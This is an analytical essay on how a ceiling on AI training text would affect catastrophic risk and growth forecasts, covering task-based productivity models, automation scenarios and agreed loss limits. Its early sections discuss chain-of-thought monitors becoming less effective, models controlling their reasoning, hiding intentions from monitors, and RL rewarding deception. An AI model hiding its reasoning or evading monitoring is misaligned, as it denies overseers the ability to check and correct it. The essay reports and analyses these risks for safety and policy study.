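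A ceiling that kept loss higher would, however, preserve current methods of auditing alignment for longer. Companies monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. According to 机器之心, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning on request. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to decline further as loss approaches 0.70.

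Kaplan replies that companies can build monitors from the stronger pretrained models too. That would work if monitors improved at least as fast as models' ability to hide their intentions, but nobody has shown that they would. Which danger is greater therefore depends on whether faulty rewards or hidden reasoning is harder to detect and correct. Intense RL could also make reasoning harder to read if it rewards answers regardless of the reasoning the model writes out.

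Researchers are only beginning to measure these effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common during RL, and describes the current discussion as mostly qualitative. With methods like this, developers might find and fix the rewards that encourage deception, which would weaken the case that RL is inherently the more dangerous route. For now, forecasters have good reason to raise their estimates of catastrophic risk somewhat for a world that relies heavily on RL, but little evidence for any particular number. In the worked example, the increase would have to reach a third to cancel the long-term benefit of the delay.

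### A sudden end to the ceiling

Progress could also restart quickly. Developers would keep buying chips during a shortage of text, and a breakthrough in learning from less data would let them use all those chips productively right away.

The earlier calculation shows roughly how big the jump could be. After 3.3 years with fixed text, a developer would be about 1.2 years behind in pretraining. If a new method then made each token about 12 times as useful, the developer could catch up in its next large training run. After five years, it would be about 2.5 years behind, and catching up fully would require each token to become about 44 times as useful.

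Such a jump would raise the chance of catastrophe after arrival, because people would have less warning. Safety tests that worked on one model might fail on the next. Companies would also be under pressure to use the method before their rivals did.

One reply is that data-saving methods have usually brought smaller improvements, ranging from 1.3-fold to about fivefold in the experiments described earlier. Developers under a natural ceiling would adopt each method as soon as it was affordable, so progress might recover gradually. But people learn language from a tiny fraction of the text a model uses, so a much larger improvement must be possible in principle.

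Another reply is that a late jump may still be better than no delay. Larsen and colleagues argue that a slowdown followed by faster progress is harmful only if the damage from the faster progress outweighs the benefit of the added time. If a breakthrough in 2030 only returned models to the level they would have reached without the ceiling, the world would have had several extra years with weaker models. The jump would be worse than having no ceiling if people used those years badly and then had to deal with two years of progress in a few months. It would also be worse if the new method took models beyond the old trend, for instance by helping them learn quickly in fields where data had always been scarce.

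### Misuse of existing models

A data ceiling would not make existing models less useful to criminals. Developers can't recall a model whose parameters anyone can download, though they can restrict access to one that runs on their own servers. Users also learn to get more out of the same model by connecting it to better tools or letting it work longer.

Slower progress at the frontier could even spread dangerous abilities. If the leading developers run short of training text first, others can catch up by copying their methods, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to match a given model. More groups would then have models about as strong as the leaders', including groups with weak security or few scruples.

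Suppose that, in the worked example, misuse of models no more capable than today's adds a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, whatever happens at the frontier. Over the four years to the end of 2030, that adds about 2 percentage points, bringing the total risk to about 12% without a ceiling and 5% with one that begins now. Such misuse makes up about a sixth of the total risk without a ceiling and two-fifths with one.

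Attackers are easier to defend against when their tools improve slowly. Hospitals and local governments can take years to replace old software, and a slowdown would give them a better chance to catch up. Defenders can also use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. The annual risk from existing models might therefore fall over time, but only if defenders did this work.

### A natural ceiling and a chosen one

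Some AI companies now want to create a ceiling deliberately. Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would have to reach a milestone before crossing a limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's example of such a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Loss appeals to Pachocki because it summarises general ability in one number and a company can check it before RL begins. It would also still work if AI did most of the research.

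A ceiling set by agreement can stay in place until safety work is ready, but a natural ceiling ends whenever somebody finds more data or a way to train with less, regardless of progress on safety. In the worked example, a successful agreement would make the "better prepared" column more likely to apply, because developers could not continue until they had reached the safety milestone. A natural ceiling would give them time to prepare but would not require them to use it.

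An agreed limit could also start to constrain developers sooner. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's newest internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If the limit were 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range for further transformative abilities, OpenAI would reach it in about two and a half months at the pace of 2026. At the slower average pace since GPT-4, it would take about ten months.

Kaplan supports pacing but thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, and scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

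A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to make their models look worse. They could alter the last phase of pretraining or add a second training objective, which would raise the measured loss without much effect on the final product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors could catch obvious tricks but might struggle to decide whether an unusual training method was a trick.

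A natural ceiling would require no negotiation, and there would be no agreement to cheat on. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stresses how hard it will be to get all the frontier developers to agree. A shortage of public text would affect companies whether or not they had signed an agreement, although those with large private collections would feel it less. An agreement would also require comparing models' losses across companies, which is difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses more tokens per word, so its models would seem closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same data.

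A sudden jump is probably a greater danger with a chosen ceiling than with a natural data shortage. Companies could keep discovering better pretraining methods while the agreement stopped them from using those methods in a large model. If the agreement collapsed, or someone stole the methods, a company could return very quickly to near the old trend. Companies facing a natural shortage also accumulate chips, but they don't yet have the method that would end the shortage. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They still favour a limit on loss without research limits, provided a competent third party enforces it. However, they think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

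Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures, including models' scores after RL, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to employees', which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. Amodei's proposals for legislation also include such evaluators, along with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

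The same measures would be useful if text ran out first. A regulator watching only loss or training compute would see pretraining slow down and might conclude that the risk was falling. Tests of finished models would show whether RL had made up for the slowdown, and evaluators inside a company could see a data-saving breakthrough before the company released the first model trained with it.

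## Growth forecasts that assume AI stays about as capable as it is

A data ceiling would lower a growth forecast only if the forecast assumed that models would improve. Most official and academic forecasts assume little improvement. Economists took what AI could do at the time, usually in 2023, and estimated how much output would rise over ten years as firms adopted it.

### The task-based method

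Most of these forecasts treat the economy as a list of tasks, such as answering a customer's email, checking an invoice or laying bricks. AI makes some of them cheaper. Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, links those savings to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If checking invoices accounted for 1% of GDP and became 10% cheaper, TFP would rise by about 0.1%.

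Nobody can measure the savings on thousands of tasks one by one, so economists multiply four averages:

TFP gain = exposed share × share worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of cost

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up substantially. Only some of these tasks are worth automating, because AI systems cost money to set up and run. The last term, labour's share of a task's cost, is included because AI saves only on labour, and tasks also use things like computers and office space. If labour is 57% of a task's cost and AI cuts the labour cost by 27%, the whole task gets about 15% cheaper.

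### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, used this method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first released that year. His inputs give

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071.

TFP would therefore be 0.71% higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu presents this as an upper limit, and he lowered it to 0.66% in the version later published in a journal.

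The 20% comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. They went through the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. GPT-4 was the newest model at the time.

Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, rather than language models. They estimated that, at the prices of the time, US firms could profitably automate only 23% of the vision tasks that AI could do.

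The 27% is the average gain in two experiments. In one, customer-service workers became 14% more productive with an assistant based on GPT-3. In the other, people doing professional writing gained 40% from the original ChatGPT. The 57% is labour's share of costs in exposed work and does not depend on AI. The calculation therefore describes systems from about 2020 to 2023.

Acemoglu thinks even this result may be too high, because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks, where it is clear what a good result looks like. Allowing for harder tasks brings his estimate below 0.53%. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, gives the examples of diagnosing a patient's cough and hiring the right candidate. Success in such tasks depends on context and may not be obvious for a long time, so a model has little to learn from except what people usually do. These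 harder tasks are largely the same ones for which training data is scarce.

### Other forecasts in the same frame

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but changed three inputs. They raised the exposed share to 60%, using a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. They raised the share worth automating to 50%, because computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year and cheaper AI would make it profitable to automate more tasks. They raised the saving to 40% by including an experiment in which programmers became 56% more productive. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because its task was narrowly defined.

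Their estimate is 6.8% over ten years (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57), or 0.68 points a year. The lowest inputs they considered reasonable give 0.07 points a year, and the highest give 1.24. As a check, they also assumed that AI would raise growth as much as earlier technologies had. The American computer boom of the late 1990s suggests about 0.8 points a year, and the spread of electricity in 1920s Europe suggests 1.3.

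The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) estimates AI's effect on each industry, then combines the industries in a model in which firms buy from one another, so cheaper accounting also lowers costs for everyone who hires accountants. It assumes a 30% gain on each task and applies it to all costs. That choice alone makes the gain about 1.75 times as large as it would be if multiplied by 57% to count only labour costs. The paper estimates that AI would add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth.

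Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) explained the range in slides presented under the same title. In the lower scenario, 23% of firms use AI after ten years, roughly the pace at which electricity spread. In the higher one, 40% do, and AI can help with more tasks. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, extended the method to other large economies. They estimated gains in labour productivity (output per worker) of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the most exposed countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom.

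*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates 14 forecasts and summarises the main assumptions behind 12 of them, including those from the bank Goldman Sachs and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

| Forecast | Exposed share | Share automated, or firms adopting | Saving on each task | Extra growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
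| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.07 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 (TFP) |
| OECD, 2024, slow adoption | Varies by industry | 23% | 30% of all costs | 0.25 (TFP) |
| OECD, 2024, fast adoption | Higher in each industry | 40% | 30% of all costs | 0.6 (TFP) |
| OECD, 2025, most exposed countries | Varies by industry | Varies by scenario | As in 2024 | 0.4 to 1.3 (labour productivity) |
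| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 40% | 23% | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | 0.15 (TFP) |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Two-thirds of jobs, to some degree | Up to a quarter of work | – | 1.5 (labour productivity) |

Much of the spread between the forecasts comes from multiplying together smaller differences in their inputs. Aghion and Bunel's exposed share is 3 times Acemoglu's, their share worth automating is 2.2 times his and their saving is 1.5 times his, which together make their result almost ten times as large. The biggest difference, in exposure, comes from two ways of rating much the same technology, so it is little evidence of how fast either side expects AI to improve. Penn Wharton's exposed share is twice Acemoglu's, and its result is also about twice his.

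Goldman Sachs's figure is about 20 times Acemoglu's, partly because it measures labour productivity rather than TFP. Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because firms invest more when their costs fall. Divided by the long-run multiplier of 1.5 that Cunningham lists for Aghion and Bunel, Goldman's 1.5 points would be about 1 point of TFP growth, or 14 times Acemoglu's figure.

The forecasts also cover different ten-year periods. Goldman Sachs's covers the decade after adoption becomes widespread, while the others begin straight away. Goldman notes that past productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology, so its estimate is compatible with weak growth in the 2020s.

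### A one-time shock

Many of these forecasts in effect assume no further progress in AI and treat it as a one-time shock. In these forecasts, firms gradually adopt a fixed technology, output settles at a higher level, and growth returns to its old rate. Aghion and Bunel say explicitly that the gains in their estimate stop once the whole economy has adopted AI.

Acemoglu's forecast fits this description best, because all of its inputs for AI come from past systems at past prices. Aghion and Bunel object that holding the 23% constant for ten years means assuming AI will not get cheaper to use. A study of Europe by Misch and colleagues at the IMF used almost the same inputs but looked only five years ahead, because the method does not capture AI's longer-term effects.

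Aghion and Bunel's own forecast assumes AI will get cheaper but not more capable. It also leaves out any help AI gives to scientists and inventors, which Aghion and Bunel think could raise growth permanently.

The OECD's higher scenario, labelled "expanded AI capabilities", does not require language models themselves to improve. Its wider exposure measure counts tasks that a model could speed up if somebody built additional software around it. A separate scenario, which adds robots that do physical work, does depend on new technology.

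Penn Wharton allows for some progress by assuming that savings rise from 25% to 40% over several decades, but its forecast still resembles a one-time shock. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032, and the total gain is 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. Over the last 20 of those years, AI adds only about 0.04 points a year.

Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could do office tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty, but no physical work. That limit is fixed in the forecast, so the projected growth comes from adoption.

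A 2023 forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek is a partial exception. They assumed that AI would make mental work, which they put at 60% of all work, 30% more productive, for a one-time gain of 18%. They then added one percentage point to annual growth for faster innovation, which would continue after adoption had finished. Other economists assume that the share of work that is automated keeps rising, and they forecast far higher growth.

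Most of these forecasts therefore hold what AI can do roughly constant, but some of them let its cost fall.

### Revisions in 2026

The OECD's economists have updated their work at least twice this year, mostly to cover more countries and refine the adoption rates. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Its central scenario assumes that AI spreads as quickly as computers and the internet did. The average gain is about 50% larger if AI spreads as quickly as mobile phones did, and 40% smaller if it spreads as slowly as electricity did.

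They keep the 30% gain on each task and the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. They cite newer experiments in legal work that found gains of 34% to 140%, but prefer a conservative figure because experimental results may not hold when firms use AI widely.

In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) now estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, compared with 0.6 in 2024. Their conference abstract puts the lower end at 0.3. Like Acemoglu, they still start from gains that researchers have already measured on particular tasks.

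A new measure from the OECD (2026) could make the exposure ratings easier to update. It links occupations to indicators of what AI can do, and separates jobs exposed to language and reasoning systems from those exposed to robotics and machine vision. If forecasters adopted it, the exposed share could rise as the indicators rose.

Aghion and Bunel do not seem to have changed their estimate. In a newspaper article with Xavier Jaravel, *Ignore the doomsayers*, they repeat the median of 0.68 and call it a lower bound.

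The US Congressional Budget Office added a productivity adjustment for AI to its baseline for the first time in February 2026, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS warns that if the recent rise in labour productivity proves temporary, the error could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years.

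### What a data ceiling would take away

A shortage of text would leave most of these forecasts intact, because firms could keep adopting existing models. A commentary from AEI, another Washington think tank, makes a similar point about banks' and consultancies' optimistic forecasts, most of which don't assume human-level AI. It quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, as saying AI could have stopped improving at the level of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 and still brought a decade of major changes.

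A ceiling on training data would slightly lower the forecasts that allow for some improvement in AI. If the saving on each task stayed at 25%, Penn Wharton's projected gain by 2035 would fall from 1.5% to about 0.9%, even if the forecast assumed the full 40% saving by then. That is a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points a year.

In the OECD's 2024 forecast, raising adoption from 23% to 40% would by itself lift the gain from 0.25 to roughly 0.43 points. The remaining 0.17 points or so depend on AI helping with more tasks, and firms could get much of that from better software around existing models.

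Aghion and Bunel's forecast is the most vulnerable to a data ceiling, because it assumes AI will get cheaper. Chips would keep improving, but developers also cut running costs by training small models on extra text, and a ceiling would make that harder. If costs stopped falling altogether, the share worth automating would stay at 23% and the forecast would drop from 0.68 to 0.31 percentage points a year. That is an extreme case, since a ceiling would affect only one of several ways to cut costs.

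Filippucci and colleagues warn against simply adding AI's contribution to existing growth projections, because those usually already assume some continued technological progress. If that progress includes better AI, a ceiling on training data could lower the projections even though these estimates of AI's contribution stayed the same.

### What continued progress would add

The table below changes Acemoglu's inputs one at a time. Most of the new values come from the other forecasts or the studies behind them.

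| Input changed | From | To | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Exposed share | 20% | 40% | 1.4% |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 80% | 2.5% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 90% | 2.4% |
| All three, to their highest values | – | – | 25% |

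Changing any one of the three inputs adds at most about 0.18 percentage points a year. But progress in AI would probably change all three at once, and because they are multiplied together, the gain would be about 25%, or 35 times Acemoglu's estimate. The 25% is only a rough guide, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes.

The saving of 90% comes from *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares Acemoglu's forecast with one that Anthropic based on how people use Claude. In both forecasts, the tasks that AI affects account for 18% to 20% of wages. But laboratory experiments show people working 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's usage data suggest 9 to 12 times as fast, which would save around 90% of the time. Anthropic forecasts that AI will add 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points to annual growth.

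*AI Economics* attributes the roughly 16-fold gap between the forecasts to this difference in speed. The difference can't explain the whole gap, because going from 27% to 90% in Acemoglu's formula raises the result only 3.3-fold. Most of the rest could come from dropping the assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating. The 90% figure is also probably too high for the average exposed task, since people tend to use Claude for work it does well.

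A data ceiling would probably limit the exposed share more than the other two inputs. To reach more of law, medicine or management, AI needs the kinds of data that are hardest to replace. Cheaper chips can still raise the share worth automating, and reinforcement learning can still increase the savings on tasks such as programming. If exposure stayed at 20% while the other two inputs rose to 80% and 90%, the gain would be about 8% over ten years. That is more than 11 times Acemoglu's figure, but a third of the gain if exposure also rose to 60%.

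Slow adoption could keep the actual gains small for years even if AI improved quickly. Shenk reports that in most industries, fewer than 10% of firms had adopted AI by May 2026, according to US Census Bureau data. He thinks the trend in adoption will be more informative than the level, especially in regulated fields such as health care.

### When only some industries improve

Growth also depends on how evenly AI's gains are spread across industries, which an average doesn't show. When an industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and it often shrinks as a share of the economy, so further improvements there add less to overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues cite US computer and electronics makers, whose total factor productivity rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007 while their share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

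One of the OECD's scenarios shows how this could happen with AI. Productivity on exposed tasks doubles in the three most exposed industries but rises by only 14% in the others. People don't buy much more of what has become cheaper, and workers and capital can't easily move between industries. Growth then depends increasingly on the industries that AI has barely improved.

A data ceiling would push the economy towards this pattern, because code is easier to replace than most other training data. Programming could keep getting cheaper while nursing, teaching and construction changed little. The economy would then lose more growth than one would expect from the slowdown in an average capability score.

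## Growth models in which AI keeps improving

Some models produce far higher growth because the share of work that AI can do keeps rising. The highest forecasts reach 18% or 30% a year, compared with about 2% a year for US income per person since 1870. A data ceiling would undermine these forecasts more than those that hold AI's abilities roughly constant, because they depend on that share continuing to rise.

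### Tasks ranked by complexity

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine would need. Walking over uneven ground takes far more compute than adding up a spreadsheet. At any time in their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which they call the automation index. The index grows exponentially, in line with the long-run growth of computing power.

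Growth then depends on how many tasks still lie above the index. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases, two of which end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task a person can.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain | Growth of about 2% a year |
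| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year and wages collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | The same, but sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 18% growth rate comes from ordinary assumptions about saving. Once machines can do every task, output grows in step with the number of machines. In the simulation, a machine produces 50% of its own value each year. The calculation subtracts 10% for wear and 4% for people's impatience to consume. It then divides by 2, a measure of how much people dislike uneven consumption over time, which gives (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04)/2 = 0.18. Growth would be 13% if a machine produced 40% of its value instead, so the exact rate is weak evidence about AI.

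Growth can also be fast without full automation, as long as machines take over a steady share of the remaining tasks each year. In the business-as-usual case, annual growth is that share divided by one minus the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set the elasticity at 0.5, so automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% growth. Automating 9% a year would produce 18%, the most that saving in the model can support. A data ceiling could therefore reduce growth a great deal without stopping AI progress. If it slowed automation from 9% a year to 3%, growth would fall from 18% to 6%.

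A data ceiling would break the assumption that the index rises steadily. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which describes the same four scenarios, the rise reflects observed trends in computing power and AI capabilities. Over the period of those trends, developers could increase their training data along with their computing power. If text ran short, computing power could stay on trend while the index fell behind. If the index rose at half the assumed rate, full automation in the baseline AGI scenario would take 40 years instead of 20. If the index stopped rising, growth would eventually stop too, because the simulations include no other technological progress.

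A ceiling on training data might leave workers better off. Korinek and Suh calculate that a government could prevent the wage collapse in the baseline AGI scenario by slowing automation from about year 14. Wages would then keep growing, but output would eventually be a very small fraction of what it could have been. A shortage of data might have a similar effect without a government policy.

### Automation bought with compute

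In Korinek and Suh's model, computing power grows by itself, but *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Epoch AI in which that growth depends on investment. The world invests part of its output in chips and in research on better hardware and algorithms. This raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. Output grows as a result, and some of it pays for more compute.

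In GATE, once effective training compute passes a threshold, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. Erdil and colleagues justify this rule partly with scaling laws such as the Chinchilla formula. But under that formula, more compute brings steady gains only if training data grows too, and GATE has no variable for training data.

They list this among the model's limitations and warn that it could make forecasts of automation too optimistic if data ran short while compute was still plentiful, especially for complex tasks that require physical experience. They recommend adding data requirements and data supply to future versions.

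The earlier example of a developer with 300 trillion tokens shows roughly how much this omission could matter. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks when text runs out, and would need 100,000 times as much effective compute to do them all. Under GATE's rule, each tenfold increase would automate another 18% of tasks. But in the example, unlimited compute with fixed text helped only as much as a 50-fold increase in compute with new text, which is about 1.7 tenfold steps. Automation would therefore rise by at most 31 percentage points, to about 41%. This is close to a worst case, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, synthetic text and algorithms that need less data.

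Without such a limit, growth in GATE becomes very fast long before AI can do every task. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports growth of more than 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, once AI can do between 50% and 70%. The paper then adds three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers can't move out of automated tasks. With these obstacles, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

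Potlogea and Ho treat these results as qualitative. They think the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. In the model, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data-centre project.

One of the three obstacles resembles a fear of a data ceiling. Investors give a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. This fear and the incomplete returns to research together lower initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. But automation in GATE always reaches 100% eventually, so the growth rates at 30% and 40% automation describe an economy passing quickly through those levels. They do not show what would happen if automation stopped there.

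### If automation stops part-way

Suppose AI can take over a share s of the tasks people now do, and no more. To find the largest possible gain, assume that AI does those tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost and that displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. If the elasticity of substitution, k, is below one, Korinek and Suh's equations imply that output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − k)).

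With k = 0.5, this is 1/(1 − s)². At an elasticity of 0.5, output depends on productivity in each task the way a journey's average speed depends on the speed over each of several equal legs. If half the legs take no time, the average speed doubles. In the same way, making half of all tasks free doubles output, and moving the workers from those tasks to the remaining ones doubles it again, so output is multiplied by 4. Making 30% of tasks free multiplies output by 1/0.49, or about 2.04.

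If the change took 20 years, it would add 3.6% a year to growth with 30% of tasks automated and 7.2% with 50%. In an economy that would otherwise grow at 2%, total growth would be 5.7% or 9.3% a year. After 20 years, growth would return to 2% because AI would have no more tasks to take over. People would remain two or four times as rich as they would have been without the automation.

Machines cost money, so the actual gains would be somewhat smaller. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions about costs and saving, output would eventually be 1.9 times as high with 30% of tasks automated and 3.4 times as high with 50%.

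The elasticity and the movement of workers matter more than the cost of machines. The table shows the output multiplier in each case, with the extra annual growth over 20 years in brackets.

| Elasticity of substitution | Displaced workers | 30% of tasks free | 50% of tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Do not move | 1.09 (0.4%) | 1.19 (0.9%) |
| 0.2 | Move to other tasks | 1.56 (2.3%) | 2.38 (4.4%) |
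| 0.5 | Do not move | 1.43 (1.8%) | 2.00 (3.5%) |
| 0.5 | Move to other tasks | 2.04 (3.6%) | 4.00 (7.2%) |
| 0.6 (close to GATE's default) | Move to other tasks | 2.44 (4.6%) | 5.66 (9.1%) |

These differences help explain why economists' estimates for similar amounts of automation differ so much. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In one of his illustrations, AI replaces all mental work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. An elasticity of 0.2 would give the same figure if workers did not move.

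Growth also depends on how fast AI automates tasks. If AI took over half of all tasks in 5 years rather than 20, the same fourfold gain would add 32% a year to growth. So even with a data ceiling, growth could be explosive for a few years, but not for decades.

Most of the potential gain comes from the last tasks to be automated. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks for free would multiply output by 100, and automating 99% would multiply it by 10,000. No economy could build enough machines to get near the second figure, but the last tasks would also account for most of a smaller gain. A data ceiling that left people with only a tenth of today's tasks would therefore still rule out most of the growth in the highest forecasts.

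The assumption that growth would go back to 2% may be too optimistic, because past growth also came from automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that US private business would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth up to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Their numbers are preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks machines had taken over in each year. A shortage of AI training data would not stop older kinds of automation, such as better tractors, so growth would probably not fall that far. But if AI had already taken over the easiest of the remaining tasks, ordinary machines would have fewer left to automate.

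There is one important exception to the rule that a ceiling ends fast growth. Korinek and Suh also consider an economy in which machines do research and the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, so no task is a strict bottleneck. Growth then speeds up without limit if

Γ/((1 − Φ)(1 − θ)) > 1.

Suppose a ceiling on training data stops automation at the same share of research tasks and production tasks. Growth still explodes if that share is above 50% when θ is zero, or above 75% when θ is −2. Here θ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and is negative if ideas get harder to find.

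But an elasticity of one is probably too high. GATE's default is based on estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, which are for capital and labour as a whole rather than for single tasks. Korinek and Suh also expect materials or energy to eventually limit such growth.

### Data as an economic input

None of these models represents data as something that firms produce, own and use. Economists who do model data this way have mostly studied the data that companies collect about their customers and operations.

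Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp treat data as information that improves predictions. Suppose forecasting mistakes cost a delivery firm $100 a day, of which $40 comes from accidents and other events that nobody could predict. If each doubling of its data halves the avoidable part, the first doubling saves the firm $30 a day, the second another $15 and the third another $7.50. The firm can never save more than $60 a day, however much data it collects. Old data also becomes less useful as customers and roads change, so the firm eventually needs all its new data to replace what has lost its value.

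In this theory, data alone could sustain long-run growth only if perfect predictions were infinitely valuable and nothing in the future were truly random. The Chinchilla formula has a similar limit, a floor below which loss can't fall. That floor does not prove that AI's economic value is limited, because a small fall in loss might let a model do a new task. But if AI only made existing predictions more accurate, a ceiling on data would reduce growth by less and less over time, since the gains from accuracy would be running out anyway.

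The conclusion changes if data helps people or machines make discoveries. A better forecast of demand saves money once, whereas a data set that helps chemists find a new material adds to the knowledge that later discoveries build on. Farboodi and Veldkamp accept that data used for discovery can sustain growth. In *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, Veldkamp and Chung compare the economics of data with that of ideas, patents and learning by doing. How a ceiling on training data affects long-run growth therefore depends on whether scarce data holds back research or only routine work.

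In earlier work, Jones and Tonetti instead emphasised that any number of firms can use the same data at once. One company can copy another's driving records without using them up, so society gains when firms share data, but a firm may keep its data private to hold off competitors. Sharing affects long-run growth in the same way as finding a new supply of data. If every platform opened its private text to all AI developers, the usable stock would jump once and then grow no faster than people wrote new text.

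This property also makes a shortage of data different from a shortage of minerals. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy that needs a raw material in fixed supply, which accounts for 10% of income. Output eventually levels off because each new machine has less of the material to work with. A fixed stock of text doesn't have this effect, since a billion copies of a model can use what it learned from the text in one training run, so a data ceiling limits the range of tasks machines can do but not the number of machines that can do them.

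*Data-Driven Automation* comes closest to combining these ideas with a model of automation. In its model, each task needs its own kind of data, although data from one task can help with others. The paper derives conditions under which the economy ends up only partly automated. It also finds that markets generally collect the wrong mix of data, and considers how a planner would change it. A government worried about a ceiling could apply the same idea by paying for data on tasks that firms neglect.

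Firms short of real data might use AI output instead. *Generative AI Meets Data Quality* (Chang, Xie and Zhang, 2025) presents a growth model in which AI-generated data is much cheaper than real-world data but leads to more errors in production. Replacing scarce data with synthetic data would then keep output growing, but by less than one would expect from the amount of data.

### The argument over weak links

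In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI gave three reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that could do most human work. First, companies could build AI workers much as they build machines, and because more workers also produce more ideas, doubling all inputs can more than double output. Second, the number of AI workers could grow very quickly. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would produce a large one-time gain. After considering nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, they concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

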